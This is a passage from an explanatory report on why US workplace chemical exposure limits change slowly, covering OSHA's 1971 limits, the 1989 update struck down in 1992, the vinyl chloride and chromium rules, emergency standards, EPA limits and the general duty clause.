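4 false alarms ÷ (29 real risks + 4 false alarms) = 12%

Neither figure measures how often regulation in general is mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner drew their cases from critics' complaints rather than from a sample of rules. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist, so a limit ten times stricter than necessary on a real hazard would not count. The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but weaker evidence that overregulation is rare. False alarms can also do serious harm. The swine flu programme vaccinated 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and caused some deaths.

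### How to tell doubt from uncertainty

Company funding is a poor guide to whether doubt is genuine. The chromium industry paid for the four-plant study, which produced strong evidence against the industry's own position. A company's private conduct is more revealing when it contradicts the company's public argument. Elkins saw such a contradiction in the limits companies used in their own plants. The American Petroleum Institute, which took OSHA to court over benzene, had concluded about thirty years earlier that the only absolutely safe concentration was zero, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

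A regulator can also compare a study's original plan with what its researchers published. The chromium consultants had stressed the value of combining data from four plants, then split the data up after finding a higher risk. Such a change may have honest reasons, but the researchers should be able to explain it and release the original analysis.

Another sign of whether doubt is genuine is how critics respond when someone produces the evidence they asked for. In 1977 NIOSH said it was troubled by a lower blood lead level because other researchers had not confirmed the findings, an objection that new studies could have answered. The chromium industry complained that OSHA lacked data on low exposures while the industry itself held such data.

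Secrecy is another warning sign. The chromium industry paid two of its consulting firms through its trade association's lawyers so that it could claim legal privilege over their work. Outsiders usually discover such arrangements only through litigation, often after the rule is final. Michaels and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who submits a study to a regulator be required to disclose whether the researchers were free to publish without the sponsor's consent. Parties would also have to certify that they had handed over all relevant data, published or not. The second requirement would have forced the chromium companies to give OSHA the four-plant study in 2004 or make a false declaration.

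## Why most US limits have not changed since 1971

Better disclosure helps only when OSHA is working on a rule, and for most substances it isn't. OSHA adopted most of its roughly 470 exposure limits together in 1971. It has since replaced about thirty of them with full standards, such as those for benzene and lead, and has said that many of the others are too weak.

### Four hundred limits in five months

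Congress wanted enforceable limits quickly, so it let OSHA turn existing federal standards and consensus standards into law without a hearing or public comment for two years after the Occupational Safety and Health Act took effect. The new limits took effect on 29 May 1971, five months after President Nixon signed the Act. OSHA took about 400 of them from rules for federal contractors, which reproduced ACGIH's 1968 list of TLVs, and about 25 from the body now called the American National Standards Institute.

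A Senate report on the bill warned that these limits "may not be as effective or up to date as is desirable" and called it essential that OSHA constantly improve them. But the Act set no deadline for OSHA to review any limit.

After the two years ended, OSHA could change a limit only through the full procedure, and from 1980 it also had to prove that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. OSHA had adopted the 1971 limits without having to prove any such risk, so replacing one required far more evidence than adopting it had.

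The 1971 limits are also outdated, because they were based on research from the 1950s and 1960s and dealt mostly with immediate effects such as irritation and poisoning, with little attention to chronic disease at lower exposures. ACGIH still reviews its list every year, and it updated about 200 of its values between 1971 and 2012.

Still, the shortcut was probably worth taking. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances through the ordinary procedure. Without the 1971 adoption, most of the other substances on its list would probably have had no federal limit.

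### The attempt to update them all at once

OSHA's slow progress also showed that it could not repair the list one substance at a time. At the rate it had managed from 1971 to 1988, the 428 substances it wanted to address would have taken about three centuries:

24 standards ÷ 17 years ≈ 1.4 a year

428 substances ÷ 1.4 a year ≈ 300 years

In June 1988 OSHA proposed a single rule to cover all 428 substances. It published the final version only seven months later, on 19 January 1989. The rule lowered 212 limits, raised one, left 51 unchanged and set limits for 164 substances that had none.

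OSHA saved time by borrowing ACGIH's latest list and considering only substances that had no legal limit or a looser one than ACGIH recommended. It left out requirements for employers to monitor the air and examine workers. For carcinogens it estimated risk with a mathematical model, but for most other substances it only checked whether studies had found harm at exposures the old limit allowed. If they had, OSHA called the risk significant and used its judgement to choose a lower limit. Sometimes it added a safety factor, setting the limit below the lowest exposure known to cause harm in case the studies had missed something.

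This could involve very little evidence, as it did for potassium hydroxide, a caustic chemical. OSHA had no data on how its effects varied with exposure, so it reasoned from sodium hydroxide, a similar chemical. According to a personal communication cited by NIOSH, a few minutes at 2 milligrams of sodium hydroxide per cubic metre of air caused noticeable irritation of the nose and throat. OSHA set the ceiling for potassium hydroxide at the same concentration. The inference was reasonable, but it gave no estimate of how many workers would be irritated at any given exposure.

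OSHA did more work on costs. It surveyed 5,700 firms, its largest survey ever, and visited 90. It concluded that 74 per cent of workplaces with hazardous chemicals already met the new limits. The rest would spend $788 million a year between them, and the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year:

$788 million ÷ 683 deaths ≈ $1.15 million per death prevented

That does not count any of the illnesses the rule would prevent. The figures made the rule look like good value, but they covered all its limits together, so no one could tell from them whether a particular limit was worth having.

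### Why the court threw out every limit

Most employers' groups and unions supported the update, but some of both sued. Industry groups complained that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and left too little time for comment. The steel industry argued that some limits were lower than the evidence justified. The AFL-CIO argued that 16 limits were too high, and that without air monitoring nobody could tell whether employers were meeting any of them. Fifteen of the 25 lawsuits were settled. The other ten challenged 23 individual limits.

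In July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. Judge Fay (1992), in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule, but required it to support each limit with the same findings it would have needed to regulate that substance alone.

Most of the limits failed because OSHA had not explained how large the risk was or why it had picked each number. The limit for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, appeared to depend on a single study that had found almost no effects in animals at several times the new limit. For aluminium welding fumes, OSHA cited no studies. It had also used safety factors without explaining how it chose them.

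Some limits failed because they were too lenient. OSHA admitted that its new limit for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that causes cancer, would still allow 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life. Its limit for vinyl bromide would allow 40. The Act lets a limit leave that much risk only if industry cannot feasibly do better, but OSHA cited its own lack of time and staff.

The court's best example on feasibility was perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. OSHA had compared dry cleaners' costs with the profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which includes funeral parlours, barbers and photography studios. Dry cleaners said their true burden was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA had not examined the solvent's other main users, companies that degrease metal parts.

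These are serious faults, and a dry cleaner had reason to object to costs based on undertakers' profits. But the court's remedy was odd, because striking down the whole rule brought back limits with even less analysis behind them. Fay accepted that OSHA had probably shown most or all of the substances to be dangerous at some level, and that its approach may have been the only practical one. He told the agency to ask Congress to change the Act, which Congress has not done.

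### The return to the old numbers

OSHA failed to get the case reheard, and the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. On 23 March 1993, inspectors stopped enforcing the new limits. The deadline for installing ventilation and other engineering controls had passed less than three months earlier, so some employers had presumably just paid for equipment that federal law no longer required. OSHA restored the old limits in a notice, *Air Contaminants* (1993), but complained there that many of them were "out of date" and did not protect workers well enough.

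| Substance | OSHA limit in 1971 | 1989 rule | Since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon disulfide (8-hour average) | 20 ppm | 4 ppm | 20 ppm |
| Carbon tetrachloride (8-hour average) | 10 ppm | 2 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Potassium hydroxide (ceiling) | None | 2 mg/m³ | None |
| Carbon dioxide (8-hour average) | 5,000 ppm | 10,000 ppm | 5,000 ppm |

Carbon dioxide was the one substance whose limit OSHA had raised, so for that gas the ruling made the law stricter. For carbon tetrachloride, the unions had gone to court because 2 ppm was too high, and ended up with 10. If risk rises in a straight line with exposure, OSHA's own estimate implies:

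3.7 deaths per 1,000 × (10 ppm ÷ 2 ppm) = 18.5 deaths per 1,000

Some workers remained covered by the 1989 limits after the ruling. It did not directly affect the 25 states and territories that ran their own programs, and some of them kept enforcing those limits. A limit on grain dust also survived, because the AFL-CIO and the grain industry had already settled their dispute with OSHA over it.

### Rules that OSHA quietly dropped

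The court's decision also ended a second update. In June 1992, less than four weeks before the ruling, OSHA had proposed similar limits for construction, shipyards and ports, along with about 220 for farming. It extended the comment period indefinitely and stopped work once it was clear there would be no appeal.

OSHA's next attempt was much smaller. In 1995 it began with 60 substances and cut the list to 20. At a meeting the following year, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. The agency then narrowed the list to seven and spent several years studying their risks and visiting workplaces, but decided not to propose a rule for any of them. During the 1992 case OSHA's lawyers had promised that the next update would include carbon tetrachloride and vinyl bromide, but neither was among the seven.

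OSHA said it gave up on some of the substances, including carbon disulfide, because exposure had fallen substantially since 1989 and industry had voluntarily introduced controls. For others, it said the analysis would have taken too much of its staff and money. An old limit is therefore poor evidence of what workers breathe now. But an employer can let exposure rise again, up to the 1971 limit, without violating any OSHA limit.

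In 2014 OSHA asked the public for ideas on faster ways to update its limits, such as assessing similar chemicals together, but no general update followed. When an agency drops a project this way, people who object have no decision to appeal and no clear date when the effort failed.

### Repeal by Congress

Congress can stop a rule much more visibly. OSHA's ergonomics rule, which it had spent more than eight years preparing, took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before a new president took office. Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority in each house overturn a recent rule if the president agrees. The Senate voted 56 to 44 and the House 223 to 206, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 20 March. (A bill to block OSHA's unfinished heat rule would act earlier, before there was a final rule to overturn.)

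A repeal of this kind is harder to recover from than a defeat in court. After losing in court, OSHA could reissue its benzene limit once it had better evidence. But the 1996 law forbids an agency to reissue a repealed rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. More evidence about strain injuries would not lift that ban, and it is unclear how different a new rule would have to be. OSHA has not issued another general ergonomics rule.

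### The silica rule for mines

A final rule can also remain in place without protecting anyone. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines instead of OSHA, issued a silica rule in April 2024. Safety+Health's *MSHA extends enforcement delay on silica rule* reports that the rule halved miners' limit to 50 µg/m³, the limit OSHA set for other workers in 2016. MSHA's *Final Rule* (2024) gave coal mines until 14 April 2025 to comply, and metal and other mines until 8 April 2026.

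Industry groups sued, and on 11 April 2025, three days before the coal deadline, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended the duty to comply. MSHA has told mine operators in a bulletin that inspectors are still enforcing the older standards. In April 2026 the agency also indefinitely postponed the changes for metal and other mines.

By then the Mine Safety and Health Administration had decided to rewrite its silica rule. It announced the plan in November 2025 and sent a draft to the White House in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine Safety Agency Sends Revised Silica Rule to White House* (2026). The White House finished its review in August (Northey and Bogardus, *White House completes review of black lung dust rule*, 2026).

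MSHA released proposed changes to its 2024 silica dust rule for mines on 10 November 2026. The proposal keeps the limit of 50 µg/m³ and the action level of 25 µg/m³ but would change the requirements for air monitoring, medical examinations, record-keeping and respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). The public will have 60 days to comment after formal publication, and MSHA plans a hearing.

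MSHA describes the changes as risk-based and says they will protect miners better. Barab (2026), a former OSHA official, argues in *MSHA Silica Proposal* that they would significantly weaken miners' protection. Hicks (2026) reports in *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* that mines would get more discretion over monitoring. This matters because a limit does little if nobody has to measure exposure, as the unions had argued about the 1989 update.

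Both administrations have put forward the same limit, but two and a half years after the final rule, no mine has to comply with it. Miners have so far waited 52 years since NIOSH recommended that concentration in 1974, compared with 43 years for construction workers.

### How the European Union revises its limits

The European Union changes its binding limits by passing new directives, which often cover several substances at once. The European Commission takes scientific advice, consults a committee representing governments, employers and unions, and proposes the limits. The European Parliament and ministers from the member states then negotiate and adopt them. Each country has to write the limits into its own law, usually within about two years, and can set stricter ones.

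In the EU, legislators vote on the exposure limits themselves, while the United States leaves an agency, OSHA, to defend each one in court. The EU's approach is close to what the Eleventh Circuit told OSHA it would need from Congress.

For example, the EU's first asbestos directive, in 1983, allowed 1 fibre of chrysotile per cubic centimetre of air. Later directives cut this to 0.6 in 1991, 0.1 in 2003 and 0.01 in 2023. The 2023 limit is a tenth of OSHA's, which dates from 1994. The EU limit mainly protects people who renovate or demolish old buildings, since the EU has banned new uses of asbestos. Member states had until December 2025 to put it into law. By December 2029 they must also require electron microscopes or similarly sensitive methods, which can detect fibres too thin for ordinary microscopes.

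Over forty years the EU cut its asbestos limit a hundredfold, but the wait for each cut grew from 8 years to 12 and then 20. Frequent revision also doesn't guarantee a strict limit. The EU set its first binding limit for silica in 2017, at 100 µg/m³, twice the limit OSHA had set the year before.

### Whether periodic review shortens the wait

Reviews can reduce harm even if they don't bring the final limit any sooner. Suppose that a substance has a limit of 10 ppm and that 1 ppm would be adequate. One country does nothing for 30 years and then moves straight to 1 ppm. Another reviews its limit every ten years, and cuts it to 5 ppm, then 2, then 1. Someone who works at the legal limit for those 30 years could breathe:

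No reviews: 10 ppm × 30 years = 300 ppm-years

Reviews: (10 × 10) + (5 × 10) + (2 × 10) = 170 ppm-years

Both countries take 30 years to reach 1 ppm, but the second allows 43 per cent less exposure during that time. If harm is proportional to exposure, it prevents 43 per cent of the harm. The benefit is smaller if most employers already keep exposure well below the limit. An intermediate limit can slow the next cut, as the old beryllium limit did.

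There is less reason to think that reviews make regulators reach an adequate limit sooner. Yearly reviews never changed the Atomic Energy Commission's beryllium limit. A review helps only if someone has new evidence and the reviewers are willing and able to act on it. Reopening a rule can also give a regulator an opportunity to loosen it, as the mine silica rule shows.

In the United States, a duty to review limits would face the same legal tests that the 1989 update failed. OSHA would have to finish about 47 limits a year to revise all of its roughly 470 once a decade. In the 43 years to 2014, it completed about 30 full standards for particular substances, or 0.7 a year. OSHA would miss nearly all of its deadlines unless Congress also let it do less analysis for each substance or gave it far more staff.

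## What made some rules fast

OSHA has occasionally worked much faster. In 1974 it cut the limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, from 500 ppm to 1 ppm. It issued the new limit less than nine months after a company reported that workers had died. The case is good evidence that a US regulator can act on a workplace disease within a year, although the industry had received its first warnings decades earlier.

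### The warnings from 1949 to 1973

In 1949 Soviet researchers reported liver damage in 15 of 48 vinyl chloride workers. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, uses company documents to trace what manufacturers learned after that. In 1954 the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a limit of 500 ppm, based on one guinea pig study from the 1930s. Five years later V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, told the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich that this concentration would cause "appreciable injury" to people who worked in it full time. Dow published animal results in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm, but the rest of the industry kept the 500 ppm limit.

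The lower figure seems to have been feasible. Dow said in 1974 that it had kept average exposure below 50 ppm since 1960 at all but one location, though Soffritti and colleagues note that the company did not always meet its own guideline.

In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined Goodrich's workers in Louisville, Kentucky, found four who had acroosteolysis, a painful disease that destroys the finger bones. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible". The trade association later hired University of Michigan researchers to study the disease, and they advised keeping vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The association's health committee refused to accept the report until the text described the cause as unknown.

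Evidence linking vinyl chloride to cancer came from Italy. In May 1970 P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm, sixty times the limit, but he warned against drawing conclusions about people. Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, then found tumours at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. European companies shared his results with American ones in November 1972, under a written agreement to keep them secret. Two months later NIOSH formally demanded all information on the chemical's hazards.

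Accounts differ on what industry representatives told NIOSH when they met on 17 July 1973. In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit treated that as the day the companies revealed the 250 ppm result. Soffritti and colleagues report that the companies mentioned only Viola's experiment at 30,000 ppm. Maltoni had by then presented his findings at a conference in Bologna, but regulators do not appear to have noticed.

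### From the first report to the final limit

Three men who had worked at Goodrich's Louisville plant died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, between September 1971 and December 1973. Creech noticed the connection, and Goodrich told NIOSH on 22 January 1974. NIOSH inspected the plant two days later. By 1 February, NIOSH and other agencies had concluded that vinyl chloride was the cause, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975).

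NIOSH usually took far longer to reach a view. Page and Munsing's *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* describes its normal procedure at the time as six to twelve months of searching the literature, perhaps three to five years of new research, and another year or so of review.

Maltoni described his experiments at an OSHA hearing on 15 February, and on 5 April OSHA issued an emergency temporary standard of 50 ppm. Such a standard takes effect on publication, without the usual comment period. To issue one, OSHA must find that workers face grave danger and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It is then supposed to issue a permanent standard within six months.

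Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry reported angiosarcoma in mice that had breathed vinyl chloride at 50 ppm, the new limit. According to OSHA's final vinyl chloride rule, 100 of the 200 mice died, and 13 of the 36 dead mice that researchers fully examined had liver tumours. On 10 May OSHA proposed to cut exposure to the lowest level that instruments could detect. By then, 13 workers were known to have died.

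After eight days of hearings in June and July, OSHA published the final rule on 4 October. It limited exposure to an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and a maximum of 5 ppm over 15 minutes. Manufacturers challenged the rule and won a postponement of its January start date, but the Second Circuit upheld the rule in January, and it took effect on 1 April 1975.

| Start of the clock | Date | To the emergency limit (April 1974) | To the final rule (October 1974) | To 1 ppm in force (April 1975) |
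|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet study finds liver damage | 1949 | 25 years | 25 years | 26 years |
| Dow recommends 50 ppm | 1961 | 13 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| US companies learn of tumours at 250 ppm | November 1972 | 17 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| Goodrich reports deaths | January 1974 | 2½ months | 8½ months | 14 months |

The 25-year figure counts from a 1949 Soviet study of liver damage other than cancer. For judging the manufacturers, 1961 is a fairer start, because Dow had by then published evidence of harm at the concentration the industry allowed. OSHA did not exist until 1971 and apparently had no evidence of cancer in workers until January 1974. It went from the February hearing to the final rule in under eight months, while the quickest rule in GAO's list for 1981 to 2010 took 15 months.

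### Why OSHA could act so quickly

The disease left very little room for argument about its cause. Angiosarcoma of the liver killed only 20 to 30 Americans a year. If 25 people in a population of 210 million develop a disease each year, a factory with 500 workers would expect one case in nearly 17,000 years:

210 million ÷ 25 = 8.4 million people for each yearly case

8.4 million ÷ 500 workers = 16,800 years

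Goodrich's plant had four deaths within about five years, counting an earlier one that Creech also identified. Nobody needed to pool data from many factories or wait for a larger study. In a contribution to Soffritti and colleagues' chapter, Charlie Clutterbuck, a British scientist who advised trade unions on vinyl chloride, asks what would have happened if the gas had caused lung cancer instead, and writes, "We may not know even today".

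The number of plants was also small. Twenty-one companies made PVC at 37 plants with about 5,000 workers, and the factories that made the gas employed another 1,500. Hundreds of thousands of people worked for firms that shaped the finished plastic, but their exposure was generally much lower. OSHA therefore had far fewer processes to investigate than it later did for silica.

OSHA also did less analysis than it would today. It published no cost estimate of its own and did not calculate how many deaths the rule would prevent. Expert witnesses could not name a safe level of exposure, and the Second Circuit accepted OSHA's choice of the lowest detectable level partly because of the mouse study. When OSHA moved almost as fast on benzene three years later, it lost in the Supreme Court because it had not shown a significant risk. OSHA might have been able to show one for vinyl chloride, given 13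 deaths and tumours in mice at a tenth of the old limit, but it would have needed time to make the case.

Britain had the same evidence and even fewer factories, yet a committee of government, employers and unions produced only a code of practice with a recommended limit of 25 ppm. A rare disease and a small industry made quick action easier but did not guarantee a strict binding limit. American unions had pressed hard for the lowest detectable level, and OSHA had the power to impose it.

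### What became of the claim that 1 ppm was infeasible

Manufacturers told the Second Circuit that they could never reach 1 ppm through engineering. They relied on a report by OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, which put the practical limit at an average of 2 to 5 ppm for plants that made vinyl chloride and 10 to 15 ppm for those that made PVC. The report also predicted that the price of vinyl chloride would rise 72 per cent, from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound, if plants had to reach the lowest detectable level.

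OSHA conceded that companies could not soon achieve 1 ppm for every job, but expected them to achieve it for most jobs most of the time. It pointed out that Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. The judges agreed, and wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They added that workers could wear respirators where engineering did not reduce exposure enough.

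Environmental Law Reporter called this a "blithe assurance". It accepted that shutting down an industry might be better than exposing people to a carcinogen, but argued that the court should have examined the consequences first. The criticism was fair on the evidence available in January 1975.

The outcome favoured OSHA. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) found that the main industries complied fully within 18 months. They spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's $1 billion estimate. Many of the improvements were predictable, such as fixing leaks and increasing ventilation. But within a year, companies began selling a process the consultant had not foreseen, which stripped leftover gas out of the plastic and also improved PVC production. The industry had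 warned that the rule would eliminate two million jobs, but it kept growing, according to Soffritti and colleagues.

The Office of Technology Assessment's other cases show that such claims are sometimes right. Foundries spent about half of what OSHA had expected on its 1987 formaldehyde limit, largely because they switched to resins that released less of the gas. But hospitals, which met a limit of 1 ppm for ethylene oxide within a year and a half, probably spent somewhat more than OSHA had estimated, and most lead smelters were still above even the old lead limit in 1994.

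### Whether deadlines make rules faster

Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 rules GAO studied. Those nine took an average of 55 months. GAO does not give an average for the rest, but it follows from the overall figure of 93 months:

(58 × 93 − 9 × 55) ÷ 49 = 100 months

Deadlines may not explain all of the nearly four-year gap, because Congress does not assign them at random. It may set them mainly for rules that already have broad support or that OSHA has nearly finished. It can also remove some of the work. At least three of the nine rules were exempt from normal requirements such as public comment on a proposal.

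One example is the rule on needlestick injuries, which can infect health workers with blood-borne diseases. Congress specified the changes it wanted, gave OSHA six months and excused it from the usual procedure. OSHA met the deadline and published the rule in January 2001. GAO counts the rule as taking 2.3 years because OSHA began work in September 1998, well before Congress passed the law. The deadline probably helped, but the exemption and the earlier work did too.

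Court deadlines can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, since people usually sue over rules that are already very late. The rule on hexavalent chromium had a court timetable and took 12.6 years, or 151 months. If GAO counted it among the nine, the other eight averaged only 43 months:

(9 × 55 − 151) ÷ 8 = 43 months

The chromium rule is also a better test than the averages, because the same agency handled the same hazard first without a binding deadline and then with one.

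### Thirteen years to a chromium limit

In July 1993 Public Citizen and a union petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard on hexavalent chromium. Safety+Health's *The fight for promulgation* recounts that OSHA refused but promised to propose an ordinary rule in 1995. OSHA missed that date, and according to Public Citizen, the petitioners sued in 1997 and lost because OSHA said it would issue a proposal by 1999. STERC's *OSHA Hexavalent Chrome PEL Page* records that OSHA missed the 1999 date as well.

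The petitioners sued again in February 2002. That December, the Third Circuit found the delay unreasonable in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002) and criticised OSHA's "indefinite delay and recalcitrance". It sent the parties to mediation to agree on a schedule. When mediation failed, the court adopted the mediator's recommendation in April 2003 and ordered OSHA to propose a rule by 4 October 2004 and finish it by 18 January 2006. It later extended the second deadline to 28 February 2006. OSHA published the proposal and the final rule on the days they were due.

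OSHA proposed no rule in the nearly ten years between the petition and the court order, despite a promised date. After the order, it took 18 months to publish a proposal and another 17 to finish the rule. This is fairly strong evidence that the court's deadline made OSHA move faster, since the hazard was the same and the industry was still fighting the rule.

The order did not control how strict the limit would be. OSHA's final rule, *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006), set a limit five times as high as the one the agency had proposed. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Issues New Chrome Rule, Critics Unsatisfied*, OSHA explained that some industries, such as welding, could not do their work under a lower limit. Public Citizen's *Hexavalent Chromium Standard Falls Short* replies that OSHA gave in to the industry without changing its estimate of the risk. By that estimate, only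 the petitioners' figure of 0.25 µg/m³ would have brought lung cancer below one extra case per 1,000 workers. The deadline may have left OSHA less time to study feasibility in difficult industries, but the agency had already had a decade to do so.

### Why emergency standards fell out of use

The chromium petitioners had first asked for an emergency temporary standard, which OSHA had used for vinyl chloride. By 1993, OSHA had not issued one for ten years. It had issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them, at least in part.

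The last was for asbestos. In 1983 OSHA lowered the limit immediately and estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. A federal appeals court ruled that the estimate was too uncertain to prove grave danger over such a short period. It also thought OSHA could get many of the benefits by enforcing the existing limit better. The ruling made the emergency power hard to use against any disease that develops slowly. Six months of exposure adds only a little to each worker's risk, so OSHA has to rely on a statistical projection, and the court wanted the public to be able to examine that projection before OSHA acted on it.

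The requirement that an emergency standard be necessary can also block OSHA from issuing one when employers act promptly. In 2006 petitioners asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had caused severe lung disease in microwave popcorn factories. OSHA officials told GAO that they could probably have shown grave danger. But manufacturers had already improved ventilation, used less diacetyl or switched to other ingredients, which left less evidence that workers needed an emergency standard.

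The six-month deadline is a third obstacle, because an agency that expects a rule to take three years has little reason to trigger it. OSHA met the deadline for vinyl chloride, but the rules it finished between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 39 months from proposal to final text.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration has an emergency power nearly identical to OSHA's and has found it easier to use. Between 1987 and 2012 it issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged any of them in court. It regulates a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a less demanding standard of judicial review. The wording of the law therefore cannot fully explain why OSHA stopped issuing emergency standards.

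### The COVID-19 standards

OSHA briefly used its emergency power again during the pandemic. Unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard in March 2020. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court declined to order one. After a change of administration, OSHA issued an emergency standard for health care employers in June 2021. It did not have a permanent rule ready six months later, so in December it withdrew everything except some record-keeping duties. In January 2025 it abandoned the permanent rule as well.

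In November 2021 OSHA issued a second emergency standard, which told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly testing and masks. It would have applied to about 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three on 13 January 2022, and OSHA withdrew it later that month. The majority held that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate the dangers of work, not a risk that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. It accepted that OSHA could act where a job's particular features made the virus especially dangerous.

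OSHA had shown that it could still write an emergency rule within months, but replacing one with a permanent rule in six months was as difficult as its officials had told GAO. The Supreme Court's objection would matter less for hazards found only at work, as most chemical exposures and industrial machines are, but OSHA would still have to prove that workers face grave danger and that an emergency rule is necessary.

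### Workplace limits from the Environmental Protection Agency

Congress has also given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a way to limit some of the chemicals that OSHA regulates. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, the EPA must evaluate chemicals on a timetable and decide, without considering cost, whether they pose an unreasonable risk to people, including workers. If one does, the EPA must issue a rule, and it considers cost only when choosing the restrictions. The EPA selected its first ten chemicals in December 2016, and in 2024 it issued rules with workplace limits for several of them, including three solvents that OSHA already regulated.

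| Substance (8-hour average) | OSHA limit | EPA limit | EPA's final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | 25 ppm | 2 ppm | May 2024 |
| Perchloroethylene | 100 ppm | 0.14 ppm | December 2024 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 10 ppm | 0.03 ppm | December 2024 |

The EPA took between seven and a half and eight years to go from selection to final rule, about as long as OSHA's average rule. Even with deadlines in the law, the process was much slower than in 1974. But the deadlines required the EPA to reach a decision, whereas OSHA had been free to leave its carbon tetrachloride limit at 10 ppm, more than 300 times the EPA's, after losing in court in 1992.

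The EPA has since revisited some of the new limits. Its methylene chloride rule banned most uses of the chemical and required most private employers who could still use it to meet the limit from August 2025. That year, under a new administration, the agency gave private laboratories until February 2027 and announced that it would reconsider the perchloroethylene rule.

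## Protection while no limit exists

Workers have some protection from a hazard for which OSHA has no limit. Employers have a general legal duty to keep them safe, some states write their own rules, and voluntary limits, insurance costs and lawsuits give companies reasons to take care. These substitutes reduce harm, but they often take effect only after someone has been hurt, and they are weakest at small firms. Even heat, which kills within hours and so leaves little doubt about the cause, still had no binding OSHA rule at the start of December 2026.

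### The general duty clause

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that "are causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm". OSHA uses the clause when it has no specific standard for a hazard. In 2009, for example, it cited a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, according to GAO.

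To defend a citation under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove that a workplace condition was a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. OSHA has to prove danger and feasibility again for each employer it cites. When an exposure limit exists, OSHA has already settled those two questions in making the rule, and an inspector mainly has to measure the air.

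OSHA doesn't have to wait for an injury before using the clause, but an injury provides much of the proof. Heat is especially hard to document in advance. OSHA's *National Emphasis Program* (2026) instructs heat inspectors to record the temperature, humidity, wind, cloud cover and how hard people were working. Most of these conditions can change by the next morning. It also gives deaths the highest priority, followed by complaints and referrals.

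An outdated limit can make the general duty clause harder to use. Under OSHA's regulations, an employer who complies with a specific standard has met the general duty for the same hazard. OSHA therefore usually can't cite a company under the clause for exposing workers to 9 ppm of carbon tetrachloride, just under the 1971 limit. A federal appeals court recognised an exception in 1987 for employers who know that a standard is inadequate, but OSHA then has to prove that the employer knew this.

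### A citation upheld and a citation thrown out

In February 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Orlando killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA had no standard for working with whales, so it cited the company under the general duty clause. The D.C. Circuit upheld the citation by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). SeaWorld's own incident reports and safety procedures were strong evidence that it recognised the danger. The company had already restricted trainers' contact with this whale, which helped OSHA show that keeping them apart was feasible.

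Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that Congress had not authorised OSHA to regulate the dangers inherent in sports and entertainment. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt a similar view and stop using the clause against risks inherent in some professional activities. The proposal was still on the agency's agenda a year later, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*.

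OSHA lost a heat case against A. H. Sturgill Roofing, an Ohio company. In August 2012 a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed with heat stroke on his first day there, and later died. The temperature was in the low 80s Fahrenheit (about 28°C). In 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears employers' appeals, threw out the citation. The majority held that OSHA had not proved that conditions on the roof were hazardous, or that the precautions it wanted would have materially reduced the danger.

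OSHA's proposed heat rule would probably have covered that roof. Its first duties apply when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reaches 80°F, and include a plan for getting new workers used to the heat. An inspector could have cited the company for having no plan, without proving that the heat that day was dangerous. Such plans matter because, according to an advocate interviewed in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can* (Garza, 2026), three out of four heat deaths at work happen in the first week on the job.

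### Seven thousand inspections and sixty citations

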